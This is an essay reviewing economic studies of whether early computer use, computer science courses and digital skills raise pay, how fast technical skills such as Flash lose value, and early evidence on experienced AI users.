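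## Whether early computer users and computer science students earned more

Schools taught computer skills partly because employers seemed to pay for them. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, found that American workers who used a computer on the job between 1984 and 1989 earned roughly 10 to 15% more than otherwise similar workers who did not. He estimated that the spread of computers could account for a third to a half of the rise during the 1980s in the extra pay that comes with education. If employers were paying for the skill itself, teaching it to children early looked like a good investment.

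Economists estimate a wage premium like this one with an equation that predicts each worker's pay. In its simplest form it is:

log(pay) = a + b × schooling + c × experience + d × computer use + everything else

Computer use is 1 for users and 0 for everyone else, and d gives the pay premium for users. If d is 0.14, users earn about 15% more than non-users with the same schooling and experience. But d measures the effect of computers only if "everything else", which includes talent, ambition and how generous the employer is, is the same on average in both groups. If firms gave computers to their best-paid staff first, d includes the extra pay those people already earned.

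The wage premium for using a computer at work grew over time. Borghans and ter Weel (2001), in *How computerization changes the UK labour market*, report that it rose in the United States from 15% in 1984 to 22.5% in 1993, and they found a premium of 21.4% in Britain in 1997. Between 1984 and 1993, the share of American workers using computers rose from 25% to 47%. If employers paid extra because the skill was scarce, the premium should have shrunk as more people learned it, unless demand grew even faster. The premium was also suspiciously large. According to a calculation in *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a premium of that size implies that the average user needed training worth two years of schooling, but few office workers can have needed that much to learn a word processor.

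### The pencil test

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, applied the same method to three large German surveys conducted between 1979 and 1992 and found a wage premium for computer use very similar to the American one. They also found large premiums for workers who used tools that almost everyone can use, namely calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, and for people who sat down while they worked.

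The pencil premium showed that the method could produce a large premium even when there was no scarce skill to pay for. Suppose office staff earn $25 an hour and warehouse staff earn $20, and only the office staff use pencils and computers. Both tools then appear to raise pay by 25%, but a pencil course would not raise the warehouse staff's pay. Adjusting for schooling and experience only partly solves this problem, because people with the same schooling and experience can have very different jobs.

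This did not prove that computer skills were worthless. Computers could also raise pay by making other skills more valuable, even if employers did not reward computer skills directly. An accountant who understands a company's finances can do far more with a spreadsheet than by hand, and her employer may pay her more for her judgement about the figures.

Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, found evidence for this explanation in the next survey from the same German series, which covered more than 30,000 people in 1998 and 1999. By then, pencil users no longer earned more than non-users and telephone users earned less, but computer users still earned about 15% more after she adjusted for the other tools. People who sat down at work also still earned more, so the method remained unreliable.

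She thinks the difference lies in what people did at work, though she calls her explanation speculative. Computers took over routine tasks that a programmer could write as rules, and they helped people with analysis and dealing with others. Between 1979 and 1999, the jobs of computer users shifted strongly towards analysis and dealing with people, while those of pencil users did not. Adjusting for personal characteristics, such as education and experience, cut her estimate of the premium by more than 30%. Adjusting for tasks cut it by about another 30%, and comparing people within the same occupation reduced it a good deal further. Someone who learns to use a computer but can't do the analysis would therefore miss much of the premium.

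### Following the same workers

Another way to deal with selection bias is to compare workers with their own past. Dolton and Makepeace (2004), in *Computer Use and Earnings in Britain*, did this with 3,694 people from a study of everyone born in Britain in one week of 1958. All of them worked full-time both in 1991, when they were 33, and in 2000, when they were 42. They had left school before the microcomputer boom, so hardly any of them had learned about computers there. Even so, 60% used a computer at work by 33 and 75% did by 42.

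Dolton and Makepeace found that computer users earned about 13.5% more than non-users after adjusting for occupation, qualifications, and reading and mathematics scores at age 11. When they compared how each person's pay had changed, the premium fell to 1.5% for men, with a confidence interval from about −2% to +5%, but was still about 8% for women.

Dolton and Makepeace warn against concluding that computers did nothing for men's pay. Comparing pay growth removes every advantage that stays the same size. Suppose a man earned 10% more in 1991 because he could use a computer, and he still earned 10% more in 2000. His pay grew as fast as that of a man who never used one, so the method misses the benefit. The method relies on people who started or stopped using computers between 1991 and 2000. If firms gave computers first to the people who would gain most from them, those who started later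 may have gained least.

When the researchers allowed the benefit of using a computer to differ between people, they concluded that some workers had earned a substantial premium. The earliest users could well be among them, but the researchers couldn't tell from their data whether those users earned more because they started early or because they were the kind of worker whose employer buys them a computer first. A lottery avoids this problem because it assigns computers at random. At Butte College, students who won free computers in a lottery did not earn measurably more than those who lost.

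### Measuring skill instead of use

All these studies recorded whether people used a computer, but the case for teaching computer skills depends on whether better users earn more. Borghans and ter Weel (2003), in *Are Computer Skills the New Basic Skills?*, tested this with a 1997 survey of British employees, comparing people who used computers for similar purposes but with different levels of skill. Greater computer skill had no substantial effect on pay. Being able to write documents and being able to do mathematical analysis both raised pay significantly, as people who put general knowledge first would expect.

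In their 2001 paper, they had also argued that the fear of a digital split between people with and without computer skills "appears unjustified". They expected practically all workers to end up using computers, and thought that a lack of computer skills probably wasn't holding anyone back. Computer use was still far from universal in 1997, when 95.5% of workers with degrees used a computer at work but only 40.2% of those without qualifications did, up from 25.3% five years earlier.

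The economists Andy Dickerson and Francis Green published a more favourable result in 2004. They used British surveys from 1997 and 2001 to measure the skills that jobs required, and found that jobs needing more computing paid more. Both results can be right. An employer may pay more for a job that involves complicated computing, while extra fluency adds little to the pay of people who already do similar work on a computer.

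Both studies relied on workers' own descriptions of their skills or jobs. *Returns to ICT Skills* (Falck, Heimisch-Roecker and Wiederhold, 2020) instead used test results from adults in 19 countries, mostly from 2011 and 2012. In a task similar to those in the test, people had to look through several job websites and bookmark the ones that did not require registration or a fee. The designers wrote their own software for the test, so that nobody would do better just because they knew Microsoft Word or Excel. The test therefore measured something closer to a general skill than a tool skill.

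People who do well on such a test might earn more because they are clever in general, so the researchers looked for differences in skill that came from luck, and found them in West Germany's old telephone network. Engineers designed it in the 1960s, when a home's distance from the main network node didn't affect call quality. About forty years later, homes beyond a certain distance couldn't get broadband without expensive building work. Many towns therefore missed out on early broadband, and people who had less chance to use the internet had weaker digital skills. The researchers made a similar comparison between countries, using the size of their old telephone networks and the fact that broadband affected young people's skills more than older people's.

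They estimated that raising an average American's digital skills to the average in Japan, the best-performing country, would raise pay by about 8%, close to the gain from an extra year of schooling. The estimate for Germany was somewhat higher. About two thirds of the gain came from people moving into occupations with more analysis and problem-solving, the kind of work that Spitz-Oener found behind the computer premium.

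This is some of the best evidence that earlier access can raise pay, because the German towns could get broadband at different times and the difference still showed in workers' pay when they were surveyed. But the survey measured pay only once, so it can't show whether the gap was closing. The researchers suspect that the gain was so large because internet skills were scarce when broadband arrived, so it may not have lasted. The result also depends on the assumption that old telephone lines affected pay only through people's digital skills, but broadband might have raised pay directly by making local firms more productive. The results held when the researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can rule out every other way the lines could have affected pay.

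Non, Dinkova and Dahmen (2021), in *Skill up or get left behind?*, followed pay for longer by linking Dutch adults' 2012 test results to official records up to 2019. People with higher digital skills earned 4 to 6% more an hour, and the gap stayed about the same for seven years. If the skills in the test had gone out of date quickly, the gap should have narrowed. However, digital and reading scores are closely correlated (0.78 across the countries Falck and colleagues studied), so part of the gap may come from reading and other general abilities.

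### Computer science courses in Maryland

Learning to program is a larger step than learning to use a computer. Researchers can measure its effects in Maryland because the state's high schools added serious computer science courses in different years, and state records follow students from school into college and work. *Computer Science for All?* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2024) used the records of 50,507 students in 58 schools.

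Comparing students who took the courses with students who didn't would mostly measure who likes computers, so the researchers looked at students who were already enrolled when their school first offered a course. These students couldn't have chosen the school for it. The researchers compared their pay with that of earlier students who had left the same school before the course began, then subtracted the change over the same years at schools that had not yet added a course or never did. If pay rose by 5% between the two groups at a school with a new course and by 3% at schools without one, they would attribute the remaining 2 percentage points to the course.

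When a school began offering a computer science course, the share of students who took one rose by about 6 percentage points. Among students who took a course because it was offered, the chance of majoring in computer science in the first year of college rose by 10 points, and the chance of earning a bachelor's degree in it rose by 5.5 points. Among students without access to the courses, 0.4% earned such a degree. The researchers call this a twelve-fold increase, but that probably overstates the gain, because the students who signed up would have been more likely than their classmates to study computing even without the course.

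The courses did not make students significantly more likely to finish high school, go to college or graduate, but they seem to have changed what students studied. In the first two years of college, the extra computer science students came mostly from engineering and other sciences, and by graduation they may also have come from the humanities and social sciences. These estimates are fairly uncertain because the courses drew in only 6 in 100 students. The researchers note that by a stricter standard, some of their strongest results would be only marginally significant.

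Liu, Conrad and Blazar (2026) found in *How High School Computer Science Courses Affect College Majors and Early-Career Earnings* that, at age 24, students whose schools had begun offering a computer science course were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have a job, and those with jobs earned about 8% more. The 8% is an average for everyone in the school, including students who never took a course. The estimates for students who did take one are too imprecise to use. Women, Black students and students from poorer families had the largest earnings gains, at 10 to 14%. Taking a course also raised the chance of a computer science degree by nearly 8 percentage points for poorer students and by 7 points for Black students, although poorer students were less likely to sign up.

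The courses themselves can't easily explain the 8% increase in average pay. Only 6 in 100 students took a course because it was offered, so if they alone had gained, their pay would have had to more than double. Computer science degrees can't explain the increase either, because only about 5.5% of those students earned an extra degree, or about one student in 300 across the whole school.

Something else may have improved at these schools in the same years, or chance may have inflated the figure. In one of the researchers' own checks, students from schools that later added a course earned about 10% less at 25 than those from comparison schools, and this gap closed with the first students to have the course for a year. The course may have closed it, but the schools may also have been catching up for other reasons. The earnings records also leave out federal employees, the self-employed and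 anyone working outside Maryland, who may include many of the state's programmers.

The evidence that the courses steered students into computing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raised pay. The earnings data stop at age 25, and at 23 for some students, which is too early to tell whether the gain will last. They also end in 2022, before the recent fall in junior programming jobs.

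Maryland's students took these courses in their teens, so the study doesn't show that children should start younger. In their 2026 brief, Liu and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether exposure in elementary and middle school would lead more students to take computer science later. They also cite studies in which advanced courses in established subjects had effects similar to those of computer science courses. In one, advanced science courses raised male students' chance of earning a science or technology degree by 6 percentage points. In another, advanced mathematics raised women's earnings by almost 30%.

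### Early computers at universities

An earlier group of computer users, university researchers, can be studied over a much longer period. American universities began installing computers in the early 1950s, and the machines were so expensive that some universities got one many years before others. The UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, about $15 million in 2025 money. New York University got one in 1952, and the University of Chicago got one in 1958. Researchers could rarely use a computer at another university, so when they could start using one depended largely on where they worked.

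In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi traced 2,200 computers at 184 universities and matched them to the papers published there. They compared each university with others that did not yet have a computer. Within each university, they also compared subjects that had done a lot of calculation by hand in the early 1940s with subjects that had done little. A general increase in university funding would raise research output in both groups, so a larger rise in the calculation-heavy subjects is better evidence that the computer caused it.

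Ten years after the first computer arrived, calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences had gained about 15% more papers than other areas, and those papers received about 22% more citations each. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% and 32%. The life and health sciences, where calculation had been less of an obstacle, had no clear gain.

Aldighieri and Malpassi think computers helped most where scientists already knew what to calculate but couldn't do it by hand. By 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson had worked out how to forecast the weather by calculation, but the method wasn't practical until meteorologists ran the equations on a computer in 1950. The scientists who took up computers were already unusually successful, which is one reason to trust the comparison between universities more than a comparison between individuals.

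These results show that access to a new technology can raise output for at least ten years, but they don't show that early universities kept their lead. The gains are relative to universities still waiting for a computer, and the comparison ends in 1969, by which time every university in the sample had one. The early universities may have built up expertise that kept them ahead, or the late ones may have caught up quickly because they could buy far better machines. The two economists cite an estimate that computers became about 100,000 times faster between 1945 and 1970.

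Their database could help settle this. Among universities that were similar in 1950, researchers could compare those that got a computer in the mid-1950s with those that got one in the mid-1960s, and check whether the gap in calculation-heavy subjects remained in 1980.

Based on their results, Aldighieri and Malpassi expect the scientific winners from AI to be determined "less by who adapts fastest" than by whose work was held back by a problem that AI can solve. If they are right, a chemist with a backlog of calculations will gain more from AI than a chemist who started using it a year earlier but had nothing useful for it to do.

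### Growing up among inventors

The strongest evidence that childhood exposure matters comes from a study of inventors, not computer users. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in early math scores explained only part of the gap.

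They then found that, among children whose families moved, those who moved to an area with many inventors when they were young were more likely to become inventors. These children were more likely to invent in the same field as the inventors around them, so growing up near people who patented medical devices led to more patents in medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if more women in their area did so, while the number of male inventors made no difference. Families that choose such places may be richer or differ in other ways, and the schools there may be better, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole effect because the pattern was so specific.

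The researchers think role models and contacts explain the effect better than general education does. A girl who knows a woman engineer can see what the job involves and may have someone to ask about getting into it. The effect of this early exposure lasts into adulthood, but the children were exposed to people who worked in a field, and giving them the tools those people used might have had no effect.

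### What the successful cases have in common

In each of the stronger cases, people got more than exposure to a technology. Maryland's students got a structured course and a route into a college subject. The scientists had years of training and problems that needed a computer. The children who became inventors had grown up around inventors. People mostly got just a computer in the cases with little or no measurable gain, such as the free desktops at Butte College and the laptops in Uruguay.

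This explanation fits the German broadband study less well. Nobody taught those households to use the internet, yet access seems to have improved their skills and pay. About two thirds of the gain came through better occupations, which suggests that many of these people already had other abilities that employers wanted. The remaining third may be a direct reward for digital skill. Casual use can apparently raise pay, at least for adults and while the skill is scarce.

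Teaching doesn't guarantee a gain either, as Pea and Kurland's Logo experiments showed. In hindsight, people can easily find some teaching, expertise or encouragement in almost any success, so the explanation needs to predict results nobody has seen yet.

Maryland is a good place to test whether the amount of teaching matters. About 85% of the students who took a course took only one, and the courses ranged from web page design to advanced programming. If the amount matters, students who took an advanced or second course should have gained more than similar students who took one introductory course. There is a hint of this in the results so far. Students in the bottom quarter for mathematics took almost entirely introductory courses, and their chance of earning a computer science degree rose least. But weak mathematics would make the degree harder whichever course they took. Liu and colleagues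 list the number and type of courses as questions for future research.

The amount of teaching also matters for AI lessons. A year-long course in an American high school usually takes well over a hundred hours, more than Beijing's minimum for AI lessons requires over twelve years. A programme as small as Beijing's might introduce some children to a field they later choose, but to have the effect that Bell and colleagues found, it would probably also need to introduce them to people who work in that field.

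## How fast technical skills lose value

Non and colleagues found that the extra pay for digital skill in the Netherlands held steady for seven years. Friedrichsen expects most of what people now learn about AI tools, including tricks for wording prompts, to be worthless in about a year. Both may be right, because the Dutch study measured more general skills. A head start in a skill loses its value once employers stop wanting that skill.

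### What employers stopped asking for

The best measurements come from job advertisements. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used 22.7 million ads from 2007 and 2019. Burning Glass Technologies had collected them from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites and recorded the skills each employer asked for, from "problem-solving" to the programming language JavaScript. The average ad listed nine skills, and the whole collection included about 15,000 different ones.

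The two economists counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 ads in 2019 and had been absent, or at most a twentieth as common, in 2007. They counted it as old if it appeared in at least 1,000 ads in 2007 and by 2019 had vanished or become at most a fifth as common. They compared ads from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, so that a change in which companies advertised online would not be mistaken for a change in skills.

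In 2019, employers asked for at least one new skill in 29% of job ads. The share was 47% for computer and mathematical jobs and below 20% for jobs in education, law and social services. About a third of the change came from specific software. Employers had started asking for the programming languages Python and R, and had largely stopped asking for the page-layout program QuarkXPress and for Adobe Flash, which was used to make web animations and games.

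Skills disappeared more slowly than they appeared. About 16% of the 2007 ads for computer and mathematical jobs, the fastest-changing group of occupations, listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. This suggests that the skills employers name in ads usually last longer than a year. It doesn't refute Friedrichsen, because employers rarely advertise for small tricks with a tool.

Deming and Noray also scored each occupation by how much its skills had changed. For each skill, they took the change in the share of ads that listed it, whether a rise or a fall, and added up the results. If the share of web designer ads listing Flash fell from 30% in 2007 to zero in 2019, while the share listing Python rose from 5% to 40%, Flash would add 0.30 to the score and Python 0.35. Computer occupations scored 4.8, against an average of 3.0, while schoolteachers scored 1.6 and drivers 1.3. The method may understate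 change in licensed professions such as medicine, because a hospital doesn't need to list new techniques in its ads if every medical school teaches them.

Experienced technical workers had to keep learning too. About 41% of ads for computer and engineering jobs listed a new skill, both for beginners and for people with twelve years' experience. In other occupations, the share was 29% for beginners and 24% for people with four or more years' experience.

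### Experience as a race

Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning on the job and skill obsolescence. In their model, a worker's pay in year t is:

pay = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is the going rate in that career, H is what the worker learned at school, and a is what he learns in each year of work. Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The worker has to learn new tasks from scratch, so what he knows loses a fraction Δ of its value each year.

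Suppose an engineer and a historian have equal knowledge and learn equally fast, but engineering pays 45% more at the start. If 3% of the engineer's tasks and 2% of the historian's are new each year, the engineer's pay lead falls to about 31% after ten years. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a small difference in the rate of change can erode a large lead.

The model also predicts that fast learners will tend to leave fast-changing fields, because they do well in any career but gain the most from staying where knowledge accumulates. Surveys that followed Americans through their twenties and early thirties fit this prediction. Graduates who scored one standard deviation above average on an aptitude test were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average scorers to work in a STEM job at 23, but only 1.6 points more likely at 34.

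### The pay lead by degree and age

To test the model, Deming and Noray used census survey data from 2009 to 2017 on the pay of American graduates aged 23 to 50. They estimated how much more graduates in certain subjects earned than graduates of the same age in other subjects.

| Degree | Pay lead early in career | Pay lead at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | about 45% | 33% |
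| Business | about 38% | 20% |

Graduates in the natural and social sciences started with a smaller lead, or none, and their relative pay rose with age. In the natural sciences, pay rose partly because many graduates went on to graduate school.

In the published figures, computer scientists and engineers lost about a quarter of their lead, and business graduates lost nearly half. An earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), reported a much steeper loss for applied STEM degrees, more than half in the first ten years of work.

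The pay advantage from technical jobs shrank more than the advantage from technical degrees. People who worked in computing or engineering without a degree in either started out earning about 40% more than other graduates, but this advantage fell to about 20% within ten years. For computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other occupations, the advantage grew with age. This fits the view that general knowledge lasts longer than tool skills, because these graduates kept benefiting from their education after leaving the jobs it had prepared them for. But many of them had moved into management, and their pay may have grown because employers promoted the most able.

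The 50-year-olds in the data graduated decades before the 23-year-olds, so the comparison mixes age with generation. If computer science degrees became more valuable over time, young graduates would look better paid than older ones even if nobody's skills had lost value. Deming and Noray found a similar pattern in another survey covering 1993 to 2017, which makes this explanation less likely. When they adjusted for aptitude scores in a smaller survey, the advantage of a computing or engineering degree barely changed.

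Historical evidence gives their explanation some further support. Using old newspaper ads, they found that technical jobs changed fastest in the 1980s, when personal computers were arriving in offices. Young STEM workers had almost no pay advantage over older ones in the mid-1970s. Their advantage was 24% between 1983 and 1988, and it had shrunk to 8% by the late 1990s.

In a fast-changing field, newcomers often have more current skills because they learned them more recently, which weakens the case that an early start gives a lasting advantage. An engineer who began in 1975 had a ten-year head start on one who began in 1985, but much of what she had learned was about older equipment.

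### How much of a head start is left

The following calculation is the author's own and comes from none of these studies. Suppose that a person gains 1 unit of skill for each year of practice, and that skill loses value at a rate d a year. One person starts H years before another, and both then keep practising. When the late starter begins, the early one is ahead by (1/d) × (1 − e^(−dH)), where e is about 2.718. After a further t years, the gap is:

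gap = (1/d) × (1 − e^(−dH)) × e^(−dt)

The last term makes the gap shrink. Once both people are practising, each gains 1 unit a year, so practice doesn't change the gap. But the early starter has more skill, and therefore loses more each year.

If d is 0.3, so that skill loses about a quarter of its value each year, someone with a three-year head start is 1.98 units ahead when the later starter begins. Five years later the lead is 0.44 units, or 22% of the original gap. If d is 0.05, the lead starts at 2.79 units and is still 2.17 units, or 78% of the original, five years later.

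The share of the gap that survives depends on d and on the time that has passed, but not on how early the early starter began. Half of any head start disappears in about 2.3 years when d is 0.3, and in about 14 years when d is 0.05. These figures are calculated from d and are unrelated to the "half-life of skills" figures quoted in business reports. Each additional year of head start adds less than the one before, because nobody can hold more than 1/d units. When d is 0.3, a ten-year head start is worth only 1.6 times as much as a three-year one.

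Late starters may learn faster, for instance because they have better lessons or easier tools. If they gain 1.5 units a year while the early starter still gains 1, they catch up after about 4.9 years when d is 0.05, and after about 2.6 years when d is 0.3. This assumes the early starter can't use the same lessons or tools. If she can, both learn faster, and the gap closes only as fast as the old skill loses value.

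Existing skill may also speed up further learning, as the compounding argument assumes. Suppose each unit of skill adds 0.1 units to what a person learns in a year. The gap then changes at a yearly rate of 0.1 minus d, the rate at which skill loses value. With d at 0.05, the gap grows from 3.24 units to 4.16 after five years. With d at 0.3, it still shrinks, but 37% of it is left after five years, compared with 22% without the faster learning.

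| Three-year head start | Gap at the start | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow loss of value (d = 0.05) | 2.79 | 2.17 |
| Fast loss of value (d = 0.3) | 1.98 | 0.44 |
| Slow loss, late starter learns 50% faster | 2.79 | about 0 |
| Fast loss, late starter learns 50% faster | 1.98 | late starter leads by 0.85 |
| Slow loss, skill speeds learning | 3.24 | 4.16 |
| Fast loss, skill speeds learning | 2.26 | 0.83 |

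Early use of AI therefore gives a lasting advantage only if existing skills lead to new learning faster than new models make those skills obsolete. The pay data offer a rough guide to plausible values for d. For people in computing and engineering jobs who had no technical degree, the pay lead halved in ten years. That is a decline of about 7% a year, which is closer to the slow case. But pay is only a rough measure of skill, and those jobs require far more than skill with one tool.

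### When Apple rejected Flash

People who had learned Flash saw it lose its market in a few years. In April 2010 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, published a letter saying that Apple would not support Flash on the iPhone, iPod or iPad. Flash was hard to learn, even for people who already knew how to program. Its user guide was more than 500 pages long, and becoming proficient could take months or years.

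*The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) tracks the decline of Flash on a large website where employers hire freelancers. The site recorded the pay rate and hours worked for each hourly job, and employers labelled their jobs with the skills they wanted. Job posts asking for Flash fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, or more than a quarter each year on average. The fall took a while to start, and the Wall Street Journal was still reporting rising demand for Flash specialists four months after Steve Jobs's letter criticising the software.

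Hourly pay for Flash work did not fall. The number of applicants per job stayed roughly constant, so competition for the remaining jobs did not increase. The hourly pay of 1,397 freelancers who had worked with Flash before the letter, measured across all their work, changed no differently from that of 1,342 similar freelancers who had worked with other technical skills.

The reason was that workers left as fast as the jobs disappeared. Departures peaked about five months after the letter, while there was still plenty of Flash work, and fewer newcomers took up Flash. Horton and Tambe explain this with a model in which a job gives workers both wages and experience. When a skill is dying, the experience is worth nothing in the next job, so newcomers will learn the skill only for higher pay. Suppose a beginner produces 80% as much as an experienced worker and values next year's earnings at 90%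 of this year's. By their formula, the beginner would need about 22% more than the going rate elsewhere to start learning the dying skill. Younger Flash workers behaved much like this, asking for more money for Flash projects than for other work.

After the letter, workers with any Flash experience worked roughly 10% fewer hours than the comparison group, and those who had worked only on Flash worked an estimated 20% fewer. The most specialised workers also sent about 10% more job applications. The estimates of hours are imprecise, but the researchers saw no sign that the gap had closed two years later.

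The losses fell mostly on older workers. Horton and Tambe divided the freelancers into three groups by the number of years since they had left school. Compared with similar non-Flash workers, the oldest group had large falls in pay and hours, while the youngest, if anything, gained. The older workers had probably built up more Flash skill, and they had fewer working years left to benefit from learning a new one.

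Flash workers' other skills also mattered. Those who listed HTML5, the web standard that took over much of Flash's work, got more hours after the letter. Those who also listed the programming languages Java or C++ had higher hourly pay. Workers whose other skills were mostly in Adobe's own products lost hours. The freelancers chose these skills themselves, so the abler ones may have known more languages, but the pattern is consistent with knowledge outside the product reducing workers' losses.

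Experience with Flash partly carried over to other work. Increasing hours on Flash by a given percentage raised a freelancer's pay on other kinds of jobs about two thirds as much as increasing hours on those other jobs by the same percentage. The researchers estimate that if the Flash workers had spent all their Flash hours on other skills instead, they would have earned 39% more in that other work by the time of Jobs's letter.

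The researchers also surveyed 186 former Flash developers, who said they had adjusted mainly by learning new skills. Paid projects were much more important for this than books or classes, and the developers were willing to work for less while they learned.

Flash is an easy case because freelancers can change the kind of project they bid for within days, and web programming has many neighbouring skills. A bookkeeper with one employer and one accounting program would find it harder to switch. The arrival of ChatGPT may be closer to the bookkeeper's situation, because it affected whole kinds of work at once. According to *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), the monthly value of contracts fell by 11.6% on average for all freelancers who had relied on the kinds of work most exposed to ChatGPT, and by 20.8% for those who kept relying on them. Here too, freelancers switched, bidding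 for more programming jobs. Those who did not switch may have had the fewest alternatives, so switching might not have saved them the whole difference.

### Being early with Hadoop

Hadoop is free software that spreads the processing of very large datasets over many computers. Companies that adopted it in the late 2000s were among the first to use what people then called big data, so their experience is a good test of whether firms gain by adopting a technology early.

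In *Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value*, Prasanna Tambe used the skills people listed on LinkedIn to estimate which companies employed Hadoop specialists. He found that investment in Hadoop between 2006 and 2011 was associated with 3% faster productivity growth, but only for companies that already had a lot of data and were located near others making similar investments. Employers in those places could find enough people who had learned Hadoop. Faster-growing companies may also have been more willing to experiment, so Hadoop may not explain all of the difference.

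Companies located away from IT talent could adopt a tool early and have nobody on staff who could use it. Tambe's article for MIT Sloan Management Review, *Why It Pays to Be Where the IT Talent Already Is*, gives the example of Sears, the American retailer, which at first struggled with Hadoop because so few people knew how to use it. Being near skilled workers helped most while a technology was new and there were few ways to learn it.

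Tambe found that being near other companies investing in the same technology mattered less for mature database technologies than for Hadoop. This suggests that location gives companies less of an advantage as a skill spreads and employers everywhere can hire for it. His data end in 2011, so they can't show whether the first Hadoop adopters' gains faded or whether later adopters caught up. Researchers could check by following the productivity of both groups after 2011.

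Workers who learned Hadoop early did not waste their effort, at least in the first few years. Deming and Noray list it among the software skills for which demand grew fastest between 2007 and 2019, so someone who learned it in 2008 had the skill before most employers wanted it. How much this raised their pay, and for how long, is unclear.

### How new programming skills spread between cities

Cities, like workers, can have a head start. In *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software*, Wachs, Feng and colleagues (2026) traced programming skills using more than 60 million questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They sorted these posts into 237 skills and identified the home cities of about three million users. They treated the ability to answer questions on a subject as evidence of skill in it.

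Researchers identified 35 skills that emerged after about 2010, including deep learning, cloud computing and blockchain. These skills began in 14 cities. Seven began in London, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, five in New York and four in Seattle. Large cities whose programmers already had a wide range of skills were more likely to produce a new one.

The new skills then spread widely. For each skill, the researchers recorded when the share of programming activity devoted to it in each of the other cities first reached the world average. By 2023, this had happened in about three quarters of the possible pairings of skill and city. That figure probably overstates how far serious expertise had spread, because some of the cities were small and a few keen programmers may have been enough to reach the average.

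Distance from where a skill originated had little effect on how quickly a city took it up. By the largest estimate, a city as far from the Bay Area as Bengaluru in India took up a skill from there about 13% more slowly than one as near as Seattle. Whether the city's programmers already had related skills mattered much more. A city with one standard deviation more of these related skills took up a new skill 34% to 74% faster, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for.

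This gives some support to the idea that existing skill speeds up learning. But the head start that helped was in related skills, which programmers could have built up with older tools. A city may also pick up a new skill because programmers who already know it move there, rather than because its own programmers learn it quickly. Wachs and colleagues did not measure how long the original cities stayed ahead, so the study shows how quickly others began but not whether they caught up.

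The same data offer indirect evidence that common skills tend to pay less. The researchers matched Stack Overflow users to American programmers in a salary survey who listed the same technologies. Routine web skills, such as designing sites in the popular program WordPress, ranked lowest, at about $98,000 a year, and building iPhone apps ranked highest, at about $152,000. The researchers attribute the low value of the web skills to their spread over the past two decades. The age of the skills alone can't explain the difference, because developers have been building iPhone apps since 2008.

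### Experience since ChatGPT

Employers may already be paying for experience differently because of AI. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) used American survey data on pay from 2018 to June 2026. It compared the quarter of jobs whose required abilities overlapped most with what AI could do, such as software development and law, with the quarter that overlapped least, such as truck driving and waiting tables. The measure of overlap predates ChatGPT, so the later pay data could not have influenced it.

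They then measured how the pay gain from an extra year of work experience changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For people about three years out of school, an extra year was worth about 0.26% more pay in exposed jobs than it would otherwise have been. For people with fifteen years there was no clear change, and for people with twenty-five years an extra year was worth about 0.12% less. The value of an extra year of schooling in exposed jobs also fell, from roughly 7.5% of pay to 6.9%.

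The researchers explain this by distinguishing knowledge that people can write down from judgement that comes from practice. AI can now cheaply supply the first kind, which is much of what schools teach. Judgement becomes more valuable alongside AI, and people gain it fastest in their first years of work. Experience with older ways of working loses value, and people late in their careers have more of it. Deming and Noray's model includes only this loss of value, so on its own it would predict that faster change lowers the wage return to experience at every career stage.

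Adding up the yearly changes gives a rough estimate that, despite the fall at twenty-five years, workers with that much experience still gained about 2.4% in pay on new entrants with the same schooling. This is slightly less than the 2.8% gained by workers with eighteen years' experience. In exposed jobs, the pay advantage of having started work earlier therefore seems to have grown a little for most of a career.

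The evidence for the early-career rise is stronger than the evidence for the late-career fall. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found some signs that the value of late-career experience was already changing before ChatGPT. When they fitted a more flexible curve, the effect was close to zero at twenty-five years of experience and clearly negative only at thirty or more. But the early-career rise was much weaker when they used a different measure of which jobs AI affects, and it could also reflect who kept their jobs. The researchers cite evidence that employment of young people fell in the most exposed occupations. If employers kept the ablest of them, experienced young workers would look better paid even if the value of experience had not changed.

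The survey did not record whether people used AI or when they started. It measured experience only as years since leaving school, so a lawyer who had used chatbots since 2022 counted the same as a colleague of the same age who had never used one.

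## What studies of AI users show

AI companies' records show when each customer opened an account, which the survey used by Levy Yeyati and colleagues did not. The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* used these dates to test whether people who have used Claude for longer get more out of it.

Anthropic sampled a million conversations on its chat website, Claude.ai, from one week in February 2026 and compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their requests took more education to understand. They also tended to work on something with Claude in several rounds, while newer users more often gave it a whole job in one instruction. A year earlier, Anthropic had suggested that experienced users would instead delegate more.

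Conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for long-standing users than for newer ones. These users may have brought tasks that Claude does well, so the researchers compared users within the same narrow kind of task, such as working out the value of a particular company. That reduced the gap to about 3 points. When they also adjusted for the Claude model, the user's country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the gap was 4 points.

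### Why the gap may not come from practice

The researchers think people may learn to use Claude better by using it, but they also give other explanations. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it is hard to say whether this favours new or experienced users. A conversation may look like a success if a new user accepts a wrong answer and says thank you, and like a failure if an experienced user spots the mistake and argues about it. But experienced users may also explain more clearly what they want, which makes it easier to tell that they got it.

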